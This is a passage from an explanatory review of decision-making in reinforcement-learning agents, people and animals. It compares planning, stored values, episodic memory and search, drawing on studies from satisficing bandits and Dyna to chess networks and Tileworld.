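This is smallest when *ε* is √(1 − γ). An agent with a discount factor of 0.99, which in effect takes into account the next 100 choices, should accept anything within 0.1 of the maximum. It loses about 10 points in total, while ordinary Thompson sampling loses 50. With a discount factor of 0.9999, the tolerance should be 0.01, and the agent loses about 100 points, while ordinary Thompson sampling loses about 5,000.

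For more complicated problems, Russo and Van Roy proved a general limit on the loss:

$$\text{loss}\le\frac{D}{1-\gamma}+\sqrt{\frac{c\,I}{1-\gamma^2}}$$

*D* is how far the chosen target falls short of the best action, *I* is the amount of information needed to identify the target, and *c* reflects how much reward the agent gives up for each unit of information. A less ambitious target increases *D* and usually reduces *I*, much as compressing a photograph can save most of the file size with a small loss of quality.

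Settling early works even better when trying one action also gives information about others. In a simulation modelled on choosing among 400 advertisements, some of which shared features, the satisficing agent averaged 1.21 points over the first 50 choices. A version that ignored the shared features averaged 0.79, and ordinary Thompson sampling averaged 0.67.

This strongly supports good-enough targets when there are many options and little time. It doesn't apply to a robot that has ten corridors to choose from and will make 10,000 trips, since the robot can try them all and then keep using the best. The analysis also assumes that the value of each action never changes. And somebody has to choose the tolerance, which raises the same problem as setting the house seller's aspiration level.

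### How a search tree grows and a forecast decays

Planning replaces much of this trial and error with computation. If an agent has ten possible actions and looks six steps ahead, it has a million sequences to compare. A computer that checks a million sequences per second finishes in one second, but would need more than 11 days to look twelve steps ahead. If each action also has three possible outcomes, six steps produce 729 million branches.

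The number of predictions a planner needs falls sharply if many sequences of actions lead to the same state. When the ten actions can lead to only 100 different states, the planner can merge the sequences that meet and needs at most 6,000 predictions for six steps. It cannot do this in a large building full of moving people, where the same situation rarely occurs twice.

A planner also needs accurate predictions. If a model is right 95% of the time at each step and never recovers from a mistake, its chance of still being right is 60% after ten steps and 8% after fifty. At 99% per step, the chance after fifty steps is about 61%. This calculation can be too pessimistic, because some errors correct themselves. A robot whose position estimate is slightly off may recover when it reaches a wall. The robot can also take one step, look again and make a new plan from what it sees.

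The calculation can also be too optimistic. A planner picks the plan with the best predicted result, so it tends to pick plans whose results the model overestimates. If a map doesn't show that a door is locked, the route through that door may look like the shortest. The model with the most accurate one-step predictions isn't always the best for planning, because one mistake about an important door can matter more than many mistakes about the furniture.

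### Why a shorter horizon can give a better plan

An agent with a poor model may do better by planning less far ahead, even with unlimited computation. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, explained this by comparing planning to fitting a curve to data. A complicated curve can pass through every point and still predict new points badly because it has fitted the noise. Planning with a long horizon can similarly fit the noise in a model.

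Suppose an action has a 50% chance of getting a robot into a room where it earns one point at every step forever. The room is worth 100 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and 10 points with a factor of 0.9. If the robot estimates the chance from five tries, its estimate is typically off by about 22 percentage points. That makes the action's estimated value wrong by about 22 points with the longer horizon (0.99) and 2 points with the shorter one. If another action reliably earns a few points at once, the robot with the longer horizon could easily ignore it because of chance results in its data.

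Jiang and colleagues therefore distinguish the true discount factor, γ_eval, from the lower one the agent plans with, γ. They proved that with probability at least 1 − δ, the agent's loss from planning with an estimated model is at most

$$\frac{\gamma_{\text{eval}}-\gamma}{(1-\gamma_{\text{eval}})(1-\gamma)}R_{\max}+\frac{2R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{1}{2n}\log\frac{2|S||A||\Pi_\gamma|}{\delta}}$$

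Here *R*_max is the largest possible reward, *n* is the number of times the agent has observed each action in each state, and |*S*| and |*A*| are the numbers of states and actions. Given the rewards and γ, |Π_γ| is the number of policies that are optimal for at least one set of transition probabilities.

The first term is the loss from ignoring later rewards, and it disappears when γ equals the true discount factor. The second comes from errors in the model. The estimated value of any single policy is probably close to its true value, but the more policies the agent compares, the more likely one of them looks much better than it is. When γ is zero, only the policy that takes the highest immediate reward in every state can be optimal, provided there are no ties. As γ approaches one, the number of policies that could be optimal rises to at least |*A*|^(|*S*|−2), as long as the best available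 reward isn't the same in every state. With ten states and two actions, that is at least 256 of the 1,024 possible policies. A longer horizon therefore reduces the first term and increases the second. More data reduces only the second, so an agent with more data should look further ahead.

The bound is too loose to use for choosing a planning horizon. In a problem with ten states, two actions, 20 observations of each action in each state and a true discount factor of 0.99, planning with a discount factor of 0.9 makes the first term 90 times the largest reward and the second at least 80 times. The total is at least 170 times the largest reward, but no policy can lose more than 100 times that reward.

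Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random Markov decision processes with ten states and two actions. For each process, they estimated models from datasets of 5, 10, 20 or 50 short runs of random actions, using 1,000 datasets of each size. They then found the exact best policy for each model under different values of the discount factor γ, and tested it in the real process with a γ of 0.99. The best γ for planning rose with the amount of data, but its average stayed below about 0.65 even with 50 runs. A γ of 0.65 corresponds to looking roughly three steps ahead, compared with 100 steps for a γ of 0.99.

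An intermediate search depth also worked best when the model was correct but too large to search fully. In RockSample, a simulated rover decides which rocks are worth collecting. The planner estimated each action's value by simulating 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 possible futures. With each number of simulations, it earned the most reward at an intermediate depth, and the best depth increased with the number of simulations.

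Randomly generated decision processes suit short planning horizons because they offer rewards nearly everywhere. But a search three steps deep is useless to a courier whose only reward is twenty steps away. In *On Structural Properties of MDPs that Bound Loss Due to Shallow Planning*, Jiang, Singh and Tewari found that even with an accurate model, the loss from a short horizon depends on how the rewards and transitions are arranged.

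An agent can set its horizon from its own data. Jiang and colleagues divided the data into three parts, planned with two and tested the result on the third, using each part as the test in turn. This horizon did nearly as well as the best fixed one at every amount of data. The horizon can also vary from place to place. *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (2019) describes a method that learns how quickly the model's errors build up around each state and adjusts the horizon to match. A robot using it could plan far ahead in a corridor it knows well and only a few steps ahead in a new one.

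### A new goal without new experience

Planning adapts to new destinations more easily than stored values do. If somebody asks the coffee robot to take a parcel to an office it has never delivered to, it can work out a route at once, provided the office is on its map. Its stored values for taking coffee to the lab don't help, because they record how good each turn is for reaching the lab. If the lab moves, the planner can change the destination without making 90 useless trips.

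A learner can prepare for different goals by storing separate values for each one. On a grid of 100 squares with four moves, this takes 40,000 values instead of the 400 needed for a single goal. Neural networks don't have to store each value separately, and Park and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach any goal from any starting point. But the training required enormous records covering the kinds of goal the robots would face. A planner can combine what it learned about two corridors on unrelated trips, but it can only reach goals that its model can represent.

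### Practising on simulated experience

An agent can also use a model to train its stored values. In *Dyna*, which Richard Sutton proposed in 1990, an agent does the following after every real step:

1. It updates the stored value of the action it has just taken, using Q-learning.
2. It records in its model what the action led to.
3. It picks several state–action pairs it has tried before, asks the model for the results, and updates their values as if it had just tried them again.

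In a small maze with 47 positions, an agent without simulated updates needed about 25 attempts to find a nearly optimal path. With five simulated updates per real step it needed about five attempts, and with 50 it needed about three. The first attempt took around 1,700 steps in each case, because the agent had no reward to learn from until it found the goal. On the second attempt, the agent with 50 updates used that reward to estimate the value of positions through much of the maze while it was still wandering near the start.

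Simulated updates are especially useful when the agent chooses them well. In *prioritised sweeping*, it starts from any value that has just changed a lot and works backwards to the states that lead there. When the lab moved, a single failed trip followed by ten such updates, with a learning rate of 1, could have corrected the values of all ten junctions.

A Dyna agent can act on its stored values immediately and use any spare time to practise in its model of the environment, so it never has to finish a search before it moves. But it practises on the model even when the model is wrong. The agent soon runs into a newly blocked path and corrects the model, but it may never discover a new shortcut, because each simulated update confirms the old values. A later version, Dyna-Q+, adds a bonus for actions the agent hasn't tried for a long time. It finds the shortcut, but it also spends time checking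 places that haven't changed.

Modern systems use neural networks for the same purpose. *When to Trust Your Model*, for example, trains a policy on runs simulated by an ensemble of networks, instead of using the ensemble to plan each decision. Short simulated runs are safer than long ones for the same reason that a poor model calls for a short horizon.

Stored values can in turn make search easier. A planner with ten actions can look three steps ahead, which gives 1,000 sequences, and use a learned value to estimate what would follow each one. If it has also learned which three actions are usually worth considering, it can look six steps ahead with 729 sequences instead of a million. MuZero, a 2020 system from DeepMind, uses both methods. It learns a model, simulates promising lines of play with it, and uses learned values to judge where they lead. The values make up for the search's limited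 depth, and the search can correct some of their errors. But MuZero needs a great deal of experience to train and still has to search before each move.

### A network that learned to plan

Researchers designed Dyna and MuZero to combine learning and planning, but studies of the puzzle game Sokoban have found that a network can develop something similar through training alone. In Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so one push into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. The DRC network in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* has no built-in model or search procedure. It learned from 250 million steps of play on an 8-by-8 board with four boxes, and it does three rounds of internal computation before each move.

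The researchers first looked for plans inside the network. They trained *linear probes*, which are very simple classifiers, to predict from the network's internal activity at each square where the agent would go and which way it would push the boxes. These probes did far better than similar probes trained only on the board, so the information probably came from the network's own computation. The predicted directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and in some cases the network dropped a blocked route and found another.

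Next, the researchers made the network wait five moves at the start of 1,000 puzzles. As it waited, the plans decoded from it predicted its later actions steadily more accurately. During training, the network began to solve more puzzles with this extra time at the same point as it developed internal plans.

The most direct test was to change the agent's plan and see what it did. The researchers built puzzles with a short route and a long one, then added patterns from the probes to the network's activity so that it represented the long route. When they altered the agent's own path, it took the long route in 90–99% of cases, depending on the layer of the network. When they altered the path of a box, the agent pushed it the long way in 56–81% of cases. With patterns from untrained probes, the rates were 28–34% for the agent's path and 4–32% for the box's. This is good evidence that the plans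 influence the agent's moves. The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, since it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaced a bad route.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, found some of the mechanism in a related network, where particular parts store future pushes in particular directions. The connections between these parts encode how each action changes a position, which amounts to part of a learned model. At an obstacle, negative activity spreads back along the planned route and erases its last few steps, so another route can replace it.

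"Model-free" means only that nobody supplied a model for training, so the finished network may still contain a model or a search. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* counts an agent as planning if it forms possible sequences of actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences and lets the result affect what it does. The Sokoban network meets this standard, but ordinary Q-learning with a table of values doesn't. The study also found signs of planning in a different type of network and in a simple version of Pac-Man, but it leaves open whether networks in general learn to plan in less orderly environments.

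An agent that learns to plan this way still needs time to plan. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) found that a network's internal plan predicted its actions about 50 steps ahead. The network sometimes walked in circles at the start of a puzzle, a habit that training had rewarded and that gave it more time to compute before it touched a box. Circling is fairly harmless in Sokoban because the boxes stay where they are, but if a robot did the same in a busy corridor, its plan might be out of date by the time it stopped.

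## Which method does best as uncertainty and complexity grow

Look-up tables, stored values and planning each do well in some tasks and badly in others, so the choice depends on what makes a task hard. Uncertainty and complexity are the usual explanations, but each covers several problems, and a method that handles one of these problems may be useless for another.

### What the two words cover

On its first day in a building, the coffee robot is uncertain because it lacks experience, and it learns something on every trip. After thousands of trips, it knows that the left corridor is crowded one time in four, but it still can't tell whether it will be crowded on the next trip. More trips won't remove this uncertainty, because it comes from chance. The building may also change. If builders move a wall overnight, some of what the robot learned becomes false.

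Averaging over many trips reduces the effect of chance but slows the robot's response to a real change, and the robot often can't tell which of the two it is seeing. Three crowded trips in a row happen by chance one time in 64, but the robot would see the same thing if the crowd had become permanent.

Complexity can mean more options at each step, a longer task or more kinds of situation. Suppose a robot has four options at each of six steps and can face 1,000 situations. The table shows what happens when one of these numbers doubles, assuming each action has one possible result and the planner examines every sequence.

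| Task | Sequences to compare when planning | Values to store when learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original task | 4,096 | 4,000 |
| Eight options | 262,144 | 8,000 |
| Twelve steps | 16,777,216 | 4,000 |
| 2,000 situations | 4,096 | 8,000 |

Of the ways a task can become more complex, added length hurts a planner by far the most. A learner doesn't have to store more for a longer task, but it needs more attempts before a reward affects how it values the early actions. Extra situations don't affect a planner that can't reach them from its current situation, but a learner has to visit each one unless it can generalise from others.

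### When stored values overtake planning

Daw, Niv and Dayan proposed in *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (2005) that the brain has both a planner and a store of learned values. Each produces an estimate of how good an action is, and the brain uses the less uncertain estimate. Uncertainty here means ignorance of the action's true value. If an animal knows that a lever gives a reward half the time, the lever's value is not uncertain, even though the next reward is a matter of chance.

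The planner makes better use of a little experience, so it is more accurate at first. But when a brain plans by skipping branches or approximating, errors build up with each step of the search, and practice doesn't remove them. Stored values avoid these errors and keep improving with practice.

Some invented numbers show how this works. Suppose the planner's uncertainty, measured as a variance, is 1/*n* + 0.02*d* after *n* trials of an action whose reward is *d* steps away. The uncertainty of the stored value is 5/*n*. The two are equal when

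$$\frac{1}{n}+0.02\,d=\frac{5}{n}\qquad\text{so}\qquad n=\frac{200}{d}$$

Suppose also that the world changes often enough for only the last 150 trials to be informative.

Daw and colleagues used the account to explain experiments in which hungry rats learned to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. After training, the experimenters made the food unattractive, either by feeding the rats beforehand or by pairing the food with illness. They then tested whether the rats still pressed the lever when no food arrived. A rat that plans should foresee the unwanted food and press less, while one that relies on a stored value should keep pressing, because nothing has yet changed the value it stored for pressing.

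| Case | Trials needed for stored values to win | Useful trials per action | Method the rule selects | What rats did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lever, moderate training | 100 | 50 | Planning | Pressed less |
| Lever, long training | 100 | 150 | Stored values | Carried on pressing |
| Two actions for two foods, long training | 100 | 75 | Planning | Responded less |
| Tray, long training | 200 | 150 | Planning | Visited less, on weaker evidence |

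Daw and colleagues found the same pattern in much fuller simulations. They also note that stored values do relatively well where one state can lead at random to many others, since a planner has to follow all those branches, while planning does relatively well where many states lead to one.

Brain injuries support the idea of two separate systems. Rats with damage to the dorsolateral striatum, a region associated with habits, still respond to the change in the food after long training. Rats with damage to part of the prefrontal cortex ignore it even after only moderate training. The evidence that the brain compares uncertainties is weaker. The model reproduces the direction of each effect, but Daw and colleagues didn't try to fit the exact numbers, and they had little evidence on where or how the brain would make the comparison.

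### Repeating the best attempt so far

On this account, planning should do best when experience is scarcest. But Lengyel and Dayan argued in *Hippocampal Contributions to Control* (2007) that episodic control, which repeats the most successful attempt it remembers, can beat planning at the very beginning of learning.

They tested it on random decision trees. In the standard tree, the agent makes two decisions, each with four possible actions. Each action leads by chance to one of three next states, with probabilities that depend on the action. After the second decision, the agent reaches an end point and collects a reward. The average rewards of the end points vary around zero with a standard deviation of 5, so an agent that chose at random would earn an average of zero.

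A planner that knew the tree perfectly and made no errors would set the upper limit. Lengyel and Dayan found an approximate formula for what it earns:

$$\mu=\bar r+\lambda_1\sigma\,\frac{1-\lambda_2^{D/2}}{1-\lambda_2^{1/2}}$$

*r̄* is the average reward over all end points, σ is how much those rewards vary, and *D* is the number of decisions. The constant λ₁ measures the gain from picking the best action instead of a random one, and λ₂ is the share of the variance in values that remains one step further back. In the standard tree, both are about 0.42. The last decision therefore adds about 2.1 points, and the first adds only 1.4 because chance mixes good and bad states before the agent reaches them. The total is about 3.5, but it would be 3.7 with two possible next states per action and 3.1 with four.

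Lengyel and Dayan then gave the planner limited experience, measured by how many times it had sampled every action in every state. They also added random errors to its estimates to represent the shortcuts a real brain has to take. These errors did the most damage early on. An agent with little experience has little reason to think one action is much better than another, so its estimates are close together and a small error can reverse their order. If errors are typically 2 points, they reverse the order of two actions about 14% of the time when the actions seem 3 points apart, and 43% of the time when they seem only half a point apart.

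The episodic controller repeats past successes instead of doing this calculation. Whenever it receives a larger reward than expected at the outset, it stores the sequence of states and actions that led there. If it later returns to one of those states, it takes the same action. If several stored sequences include that state, it follows the one with the highest reward.

In the simulations, the episodic controller beat the error-prone planner when experience was scarce. With the planner's errors held at the same size, the lead lasted longer as the number of possible next states rose from two to three and then to four. But with more experience, the episodic controller's performance soon levelled off while still rather poor.

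An episodic controller levels off partly because it can't distinguish a good action from a lucky one. Just after a meeting, the coffee robot averages 35 points in the left corridor and 60 in the right. But once the controller has had one clear trip on the left, the highest score it remembers is 80. It then goes left after every meeting and scores 25 points less per trip, on average, than it would on the right.

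#### How far the result carries

The planner lost to the episodic controller because of errors whose size Lengyel and Dayan set by hand. The standard tree has only 144 branches, which a computer can search exactly, and without errors the planner did better at every stage. So for a machine, the result matters only in trees too big to search well. They found that the planner lost a larger share of its reward to the same errors in a tree with 12 decisions, but they compared it with the episodic controller only in small trees.

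The trees were also simpler than most real tasks. An agent could never return to an earlier state, and it sampled every action equally often, so it didn't have to choose what to explore. The mathematical analysis covers only the planners, so the evidence for episodic control comes from simulation.

The formal analysis also didn't include a changing world. Lengyel and Dayan suggest that change should favour episodic control, because change keeps useful experience scarce. But memories also go out of date. If the lab moves, a controller that always repeats its best trip will keep going to the old lab forever, since no later trip can beat the 100 points in its memory. Q-learning with ten junctions stopped going there after 90 useless trips.

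Forgetting is one remedy. *Forgetting Enhances Episodic Control With Structured Memories* found in simulations that forgetting can improve an agent that uses only episodic control, provided its description of each state includes some information about how states are related. Another remedy is to store the context with each memory, which *Toward the Emergence of Intelligent Control* argues helps an agent retrieve the right memory when old knowledge conflicts with new.

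### Why a record of the past stays small

Episodic control, a kind of look-up table, gained on the planner as the trees became more complex. Ginsberg's counting argument seems to imply that look-up tables should instead do worse as complexity increases, because complete tables grow extremely fast.

A complete table needs an entry for every decision point, while an agent's record covers only the points it has reached. A tree with 12 decisions in a row and three possible results for each action has 265,720 decision points. With four possible results, it has about 5.6 million. An agent that has made 100 trips through either tree has reached at most 1,200 of them. The size of its record depends on how long it has been acting, however complicated the world is.

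But a small record leaves gaps. After five steps in the tree with three results per action, the agent could be at any of 243 decision points, and 100 trips can cover at most 100 of them. After eight steps there are 6,561, and the record covers at most 1.5%. Episodic control is therefore most useful when a task is short or its results are predictable enough that the agent returns to decision points it remembers.

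*Reinforcement Learning and Episodic Memory in Humans and Animals* points out that, outside such trees, an agent may never meet exactly the same situation again. It then has to act on memories of similar situations, which raises the same problem as estimating answers from the nearest entries in a look-up table.

*Why might animals remember?* describes later simulations in which Zeng and colleagues compared three learning agents. One had no episodic memory, one replayed its memories between trials to train its stored values, and one used a form of episodic control. The episodic controller again learned fastest, but it explored less and tended to get stuck with a mediocre solution. The agent that replayed its memories did better in the long run. Replay lets an agent learn from one good trip many times without assuming it can't do better.

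### What people and animals do

If the brain relies on whichever method is less uncertain, people should use single memories more when their running averages are unreliable. Nicholas, Daw and colleagues tested this with a card game in *Uncertainty alters the balance between incremental learning and episodic memory* (2022). Players chose between two decks, one worth 63 cents a card on average and the other 37. Which deck was better changed without warning, about every 10 turns in one setting and every 20 in the other. Each card also showed an object, which could appear once more 9 to 30 turns later with the same value. So players could go by a deck's recent results or by their memory of what a single object had been worth.

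The 254 players relied more on remembered objects when the decks changed more often, and also just after a deck had changed. A second group of 223 did the same. This supports the idea that people shift towards single memories when averages become unreliable. But an object in this game always kept its value, so a player with perfect recall should have relied on that memory every time. The random variation in the decks' payouts also stayed the same throughout, so the results don't show whether increasing it would have the same effect as changing the decks more often.

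There is also some evidence from the brain. Iyer (2025), in *One shot reinforcement learning decisions engage hippocampus*, links decisions based on a single experience to the hippocampus, the region Lengyel and Dayan had proposed for episodic control. In older animal studies, control shifted from the hippocampus to the striatum with repeated training, as expected if memories come first and habits later. Lengyel and Dayan note that those studies hadn't tested for a planning stage in between.

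#### More options and less predictable results

In *Task complexity interacts with state-space uncertainty*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2019) varied complexity and uncertainty separately. Twenty-four adults made two choices in a row to win coloured tokens, whose cash values changed from trial to trial. The second choice had either two or four options. Actions led to their usual result 90% of the time in some blocks and 50% in others.

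People planned more when they had more options, although the researchers had expected extra options to overload their planning and make them fall back on stored values. People relied more on stored values when results were unpredictable. Stored values again had the advantage when there were both four options and 50–50 results.

This doesn't contradict Lengyel and Dayan, because four options are still few enough to think through. Extra options also give a person less experience with each one, which makes stored values less accurate, as it did for the rats with two actions. When results are 50–50, even a perfect plan reaches the intended state only half the time, so planning helps less. The estimates of how much people planned come from fitting 117 versions of a model to their choices, but a separate measure, how often people made the best choice, supported the same conclusion.

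#### Planning when it pays

People may also avoid planning because it takes effort, even when their plans would be accurate. Zhu, Syan and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive integration of model-based and model-free strategies in human reinforcement learning*, had people move a robotic handle through 25 small mazes, ten times each. Eighteen people could see the maze and another 18 had to feel their way. Both groups relied mostly on planning at first and more on stored values later. Those who could see the maze had an accurate map from the start, so doubt about the map can't explain their shift.

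It could still come from errors in the planning itself, which Daw and colleagues' account allows for. People relied more on stored values when they were far from the goal, as that account predicts, but data from a similar virtual-reality maze showed no clear effect of distance. People who relied more on stored values also moved faster and, in the visible mazes, took longer routes, as we would expect if they were accepting a slightly worse path in order to think less.

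When Zhu and colleagues simulated an agent that relied only on stored values, using Q-learning, it seldom reached the target. People had apparently used planning to find the routes they later repeated by habit. In another widely used task, though, people often start with stored values and plan more later.

The clearest test of whether people plan only when it earns them more used that task, which is described in *Competition and Cooperation Between Multiple Reinforcement Learning Systems* by Kool, Cushman and Gershman. Players choose a spaceship, which usually flies to a particular planet, and then an alien who may give them treasure. Simulated planners earned no more than simulated habit learners, although the task looks as if it should reward planning. Among 197 people, those who planned more didn't earn significantly more either. Kool and colleagues designed a new version with predictable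 flights and more informative rewards, in which planning increased earnings.

They then multiplied the rewards by five on some trials. People planned more on those trials in the new version, but not in the original. Suppose planning normally adds half a point and the effort feels like losing one point. Planning isn't worth the effort at ordinary stakes, but it is when the rewards are five times as large, because it then adds 2.5 points. If planning adds nothing, larger rewards don't make it worth the effort.

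A rule that compares only uncertainty can't explain this result, since larger rewards don't make either method more accurate. *The case for value as a common currency in decision-making* suggests that uncertainty is probably one part of a wider comparison that includes time and mental effort. But calculating the benefit of planning before each choice would lead to the usual regress. Kool and colleagues propose that people instead learn from experience how worthwhile each method is in a given task, much as they learn the value of an action.

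A still simpler mechanism might explain part of the shift towards habit. *Cognitive computational model reveals repetition bias in a sequential decision-making task* suggests that people may just become more likely to repeat an action each time they take it. Their behaviour could then look as if they were weighing benefit against effort when they were not. This would be a better explanation for the gradual change in Zhu and colleagues' mazes than for the effect of larger rewards, because reward size varied from trial to trial.

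### Chess with and without search

Researchers can use chess to measure the trade-off between search and stored knowledge. The rules never change and both players see the whole board, so the difficulty comes almost entirely from complexity.

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, trained a neural network to play chess without looking ahead. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish, a leading chess program, evaluate each legal move for 50 milliseconds. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations, which the network learned to predict. The network plays by scoring every legal move and choosing the one with the highest score.

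The network reached a rating of 2895 in fast online games against people, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorising positions, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. But against other programs it was weaker than the version of Stockfish used to train it, with a rating of 2299 against 2711. A gap of 412 rating points means the stronger player should score about 91% in games between the two.

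Without search, the network also had trouble finishing games. When it was winning overwhelmingly, many moves had almost the same score, and it sometimes switched between different ways of winning without completing any of them. The robot that kept switching the light on and off had the same problem. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the network's problem by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves in such positions.

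#### What search adds

The same tournament included two programs that can play with or without search. AlphaZero's policy network, which suggests moves directly, was rated 1777 on its own and 2470 with 400 simulated lines of play per move. For Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program of the same type, the figures were 2292 and 2858.

Each further increase in search adds less playing strength. In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026), a network's rating rose from 1658 without search to 3251 with 100,000 searches per move, which took under five seconds on a consumer graphics card. The final tenfold increase, from 10,000 to 100,000 searches, added only 137 rating points. A program with plenty of time loses nothing by doing the full search, but one about to run out of time can do a tenth of it and still expect to score 31% in games against the full-search version.

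Newer networks play better without search than earlier ones did, but search still improves play. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a network design suited to the geometry of the board. *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026) reports that one such network is rated about 2374 without search, on a scale for programs. The design also added more than 100 points to the rating of Leela, which uses search, and helped it beat Stockfish in tournaments. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) reports that Stockfish was rated 3652 and Leela 3444, both with search, on a separate list in April 2026.

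#### The exchange rate

Training can replace some search because it stores the results of earlier search. Leela's policy network, for example, learns to predict how often the program's own search will explore each move, as *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) explains. The improved network then guides the next search.

Storing results saves computation only if the agent uses them often enough. Stockfish took 8,864 days of processor time, or about 24 years, to produce the judgements used to train Ruoss and colleagues' network. During a game, Stockfish could judge every legal move in about 1.5 seconds a turn. Even if training and running the network took no computation, it would have to choose around 500 million moves to save as much as the judgements required. Storing the results therefore makes sense for a program that millions of people play against, but not for one that will play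 a single match.

More search can't always make up for a weaker network. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* also tested a much smaller network trained to imitate the main one. With 100,000 searches per move, the smaller network reached a rating of 2873, still about 240 points below the main network with 10,000. It didn't necessarily use ten times as much computation, because each search with the smaller network should require less.

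In 2021, the researcher Andy Jones measured how far extra computation in training can replace computation during play in Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides. With ten times as much computation in training, a program needed only about a fifteenth as much during the game to play equally well. The rate is probably different for chess, and it should be worse for an agent whose world keeps changing, because the agent has to repeat some of the training.

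### Which method suits which conditions

The table brings these results together with those on look-up tables, learning and planning. Experiments show which method people use, but this is only indirect evidence that the method works best.

| Conditions | Favoured method | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Few situations, almost no time to choose, answers that stay correct | Look-up table | Proof by exhaustive calculation, for chess endgames |
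| Unlimited experience of a task that never changes | Stored values | Proof, for Q-learning with a table of values |
| A model based on little data | Planning only a few steps ahead | Proof of a loose bound, and simulation |
| Very little experience and error-prone search | Repeating the best remembered sequence | Simulation (Lengyel and Dayan) |
| Long practice, a fairly stable task and a distant reward | Stored values | Simulation, consistent with experiments on rats (Daw and colleagues) |
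| A known change in what the agent wants | Planning | Simulation, consistent with experiments on rats (Daw and colleagues) |
| Frequent change, but single memories that stay accurate | Single remembered events | Experiment with people (Nicholas and colleagues) |
| More options and predictable results | Planning | Experiment with people (Kim and colleagues) |
| More options and unpredictable results | Stored values | Experiment with people (Kim and colleagues) |
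| A vast number of situations, exact rules and seconds to think | Planning guided by learned values | Experiment with chess programs (Ruoss and colleagues) |
| Every problem in some large families of planning problems | No small, fast policy always succeeds | Proof, given an unproved assumption about complexity |

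## Experiments with agents that must act while the world changes

Most experiments comparing planning with stored values pause the world while the agent thinks. Mugan and MacIver's predator waited for the prey to finish its simulations, and a chess position stays the same however long a player takes. These pauses favour planning. To test whether timely, good-enough decisions are better, researchers need a world that keeps changing while the agent deliberates.

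### Plans that rule options out

Bratman, Israel and Pollack's *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning* (1988) proposed a design for agents that must act while the world changes. Its central idea is that a plan reduces how much an agent has to think, as well as guiding what it does. Once an agent has planned to attend a meeting at one o'clock, it can concentrate on how to get there and ignore everything else it could do at that hour.

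In their design, each new option goes through a *compatibility filter*, which blocks options that conflict with the agent's existing plans. The agent deliberates only about the options that get through. The filter saves computation only if it takes much less than deliberation, so it might check only whether two activities overlap in time. A filter this simple will sometimes block a compatible option or let through an incompatible one.

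Plans also have to leave details open. An agent that intends to spend all its cash on lunch can still plan to buy a book, because it could pay by card. If it had already decided to pay cash for the book, the two plans would conflict.

An agent that always kept to its plans would miss important news, so the design includes an *override*, a list of conditions under which the agent reconsiders a plan in light of a new option that conflicts with it. Bratman and colleagues call an agent cautious when it reconsiders and bold when it carries on.

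They illustrate this with Rosie, a robot that repairs computer equipment. Rosie takes a new tube to replace the one in a faulty display. If the only fault is that somebody turned the contrast down, reconsidering the plan is worthwhile, because turning it up takes much less work than fitting a tube. If the old tube can be repaired, but repair is only slightly better than replacement, working this out may not be worth the time. Rosie may also find a slightly better spare tube at the site, but it should fit the one it brought if comparing the two would keep it from important work. A well-designed agent can therefore choose the worse of two available options.

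A designer might set the override by comparing the time reconsidering takes with the time it saves on average. Suppose reconsidering takes five minutes and saves 40 minutes whenever it changes the plan. If a certain kind of surprise changes the plan one time in four, reconsidering saves ten minutes on average and is worth doing. If it changes the plan only one time in twenty, the average saving is two minutes, and the robot should carry on, even though it will sometimes miss a saving of 40 minutes.

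No override can avoid all such mistakes. To deliberate only when it would lead to a worthwhile change, an agent would have to know the result in advance, and then it wouldn't need to deliberate. But Bratman and colleagues suggest that an agent might adjust its own override, reconsidering less readily after too much fruitless deliberation and more readily after too many missed opportunities.

### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

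In *Introducing the Tileworld*, Pollack and Ringuette (1990) described a simulated world they were using to test this proposal. An agent moves tiles around a grid and into holes while objects appear and disappear at rates the experimenter chooses.

In *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, Kinny and Georgeff (1991) used a simpler version of Tileworld, in which the agent scores by reaching a hole before it vanishes. They varied how much the world changed during each of the agent's moves and how long the agent took to plan. Their bold agent finished each plan before making another, and their cautious agent made a new plan after every step.

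Suppose a hole is ten moves away and planning takes as long as four moves. The bold agent plans once and reaches the hole in the time it takes to make 14 moves. The cautious agent plans ten times and needs as long as 50 moves, by which point the hole has probably gone. If planning takes only half a move, the times are 10.5 and 15. The cautious agent is then not much slower, and it avoids walking to holes that have already vanished.

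The results followed this pattern, with bold agents doing better when planning was slow and cautious ones catching up in fast-changing worlds where planning was quick. Kinny and Georgeff then tried a bold agent that made a new plan early only if its target vanished. It beat the more cautious agents at every rate of change. Checking whether the target was still there took little computation and gave the agent most of the benefit of constant replanning without the delay. If the hole in the example vanishes after three moves, this agent avoids the remaining seven moves and makes just one extra plan.

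This result might depend on how simple the world was. A plan was little more than a route to a hole, so an agent seldom gained much by reconsidering it. Pollack addressed this in *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy* by making Tileworld more complicated. Tiles and holes now had shapes, and matching them earned extra points. The agent could carry several tiles at once, but doing so used more fuel, and the agent had to refuel at a petrol station.

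Pollack compared 14 degrees of commitment at 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each combination. More committed agents generally scored higher. The most committed agent beat the least committed one by a statistically significant margin except at the slowest and fastest rates. The margin was largest at intermediate rates, where it reached about 0.1 on a normalised score.

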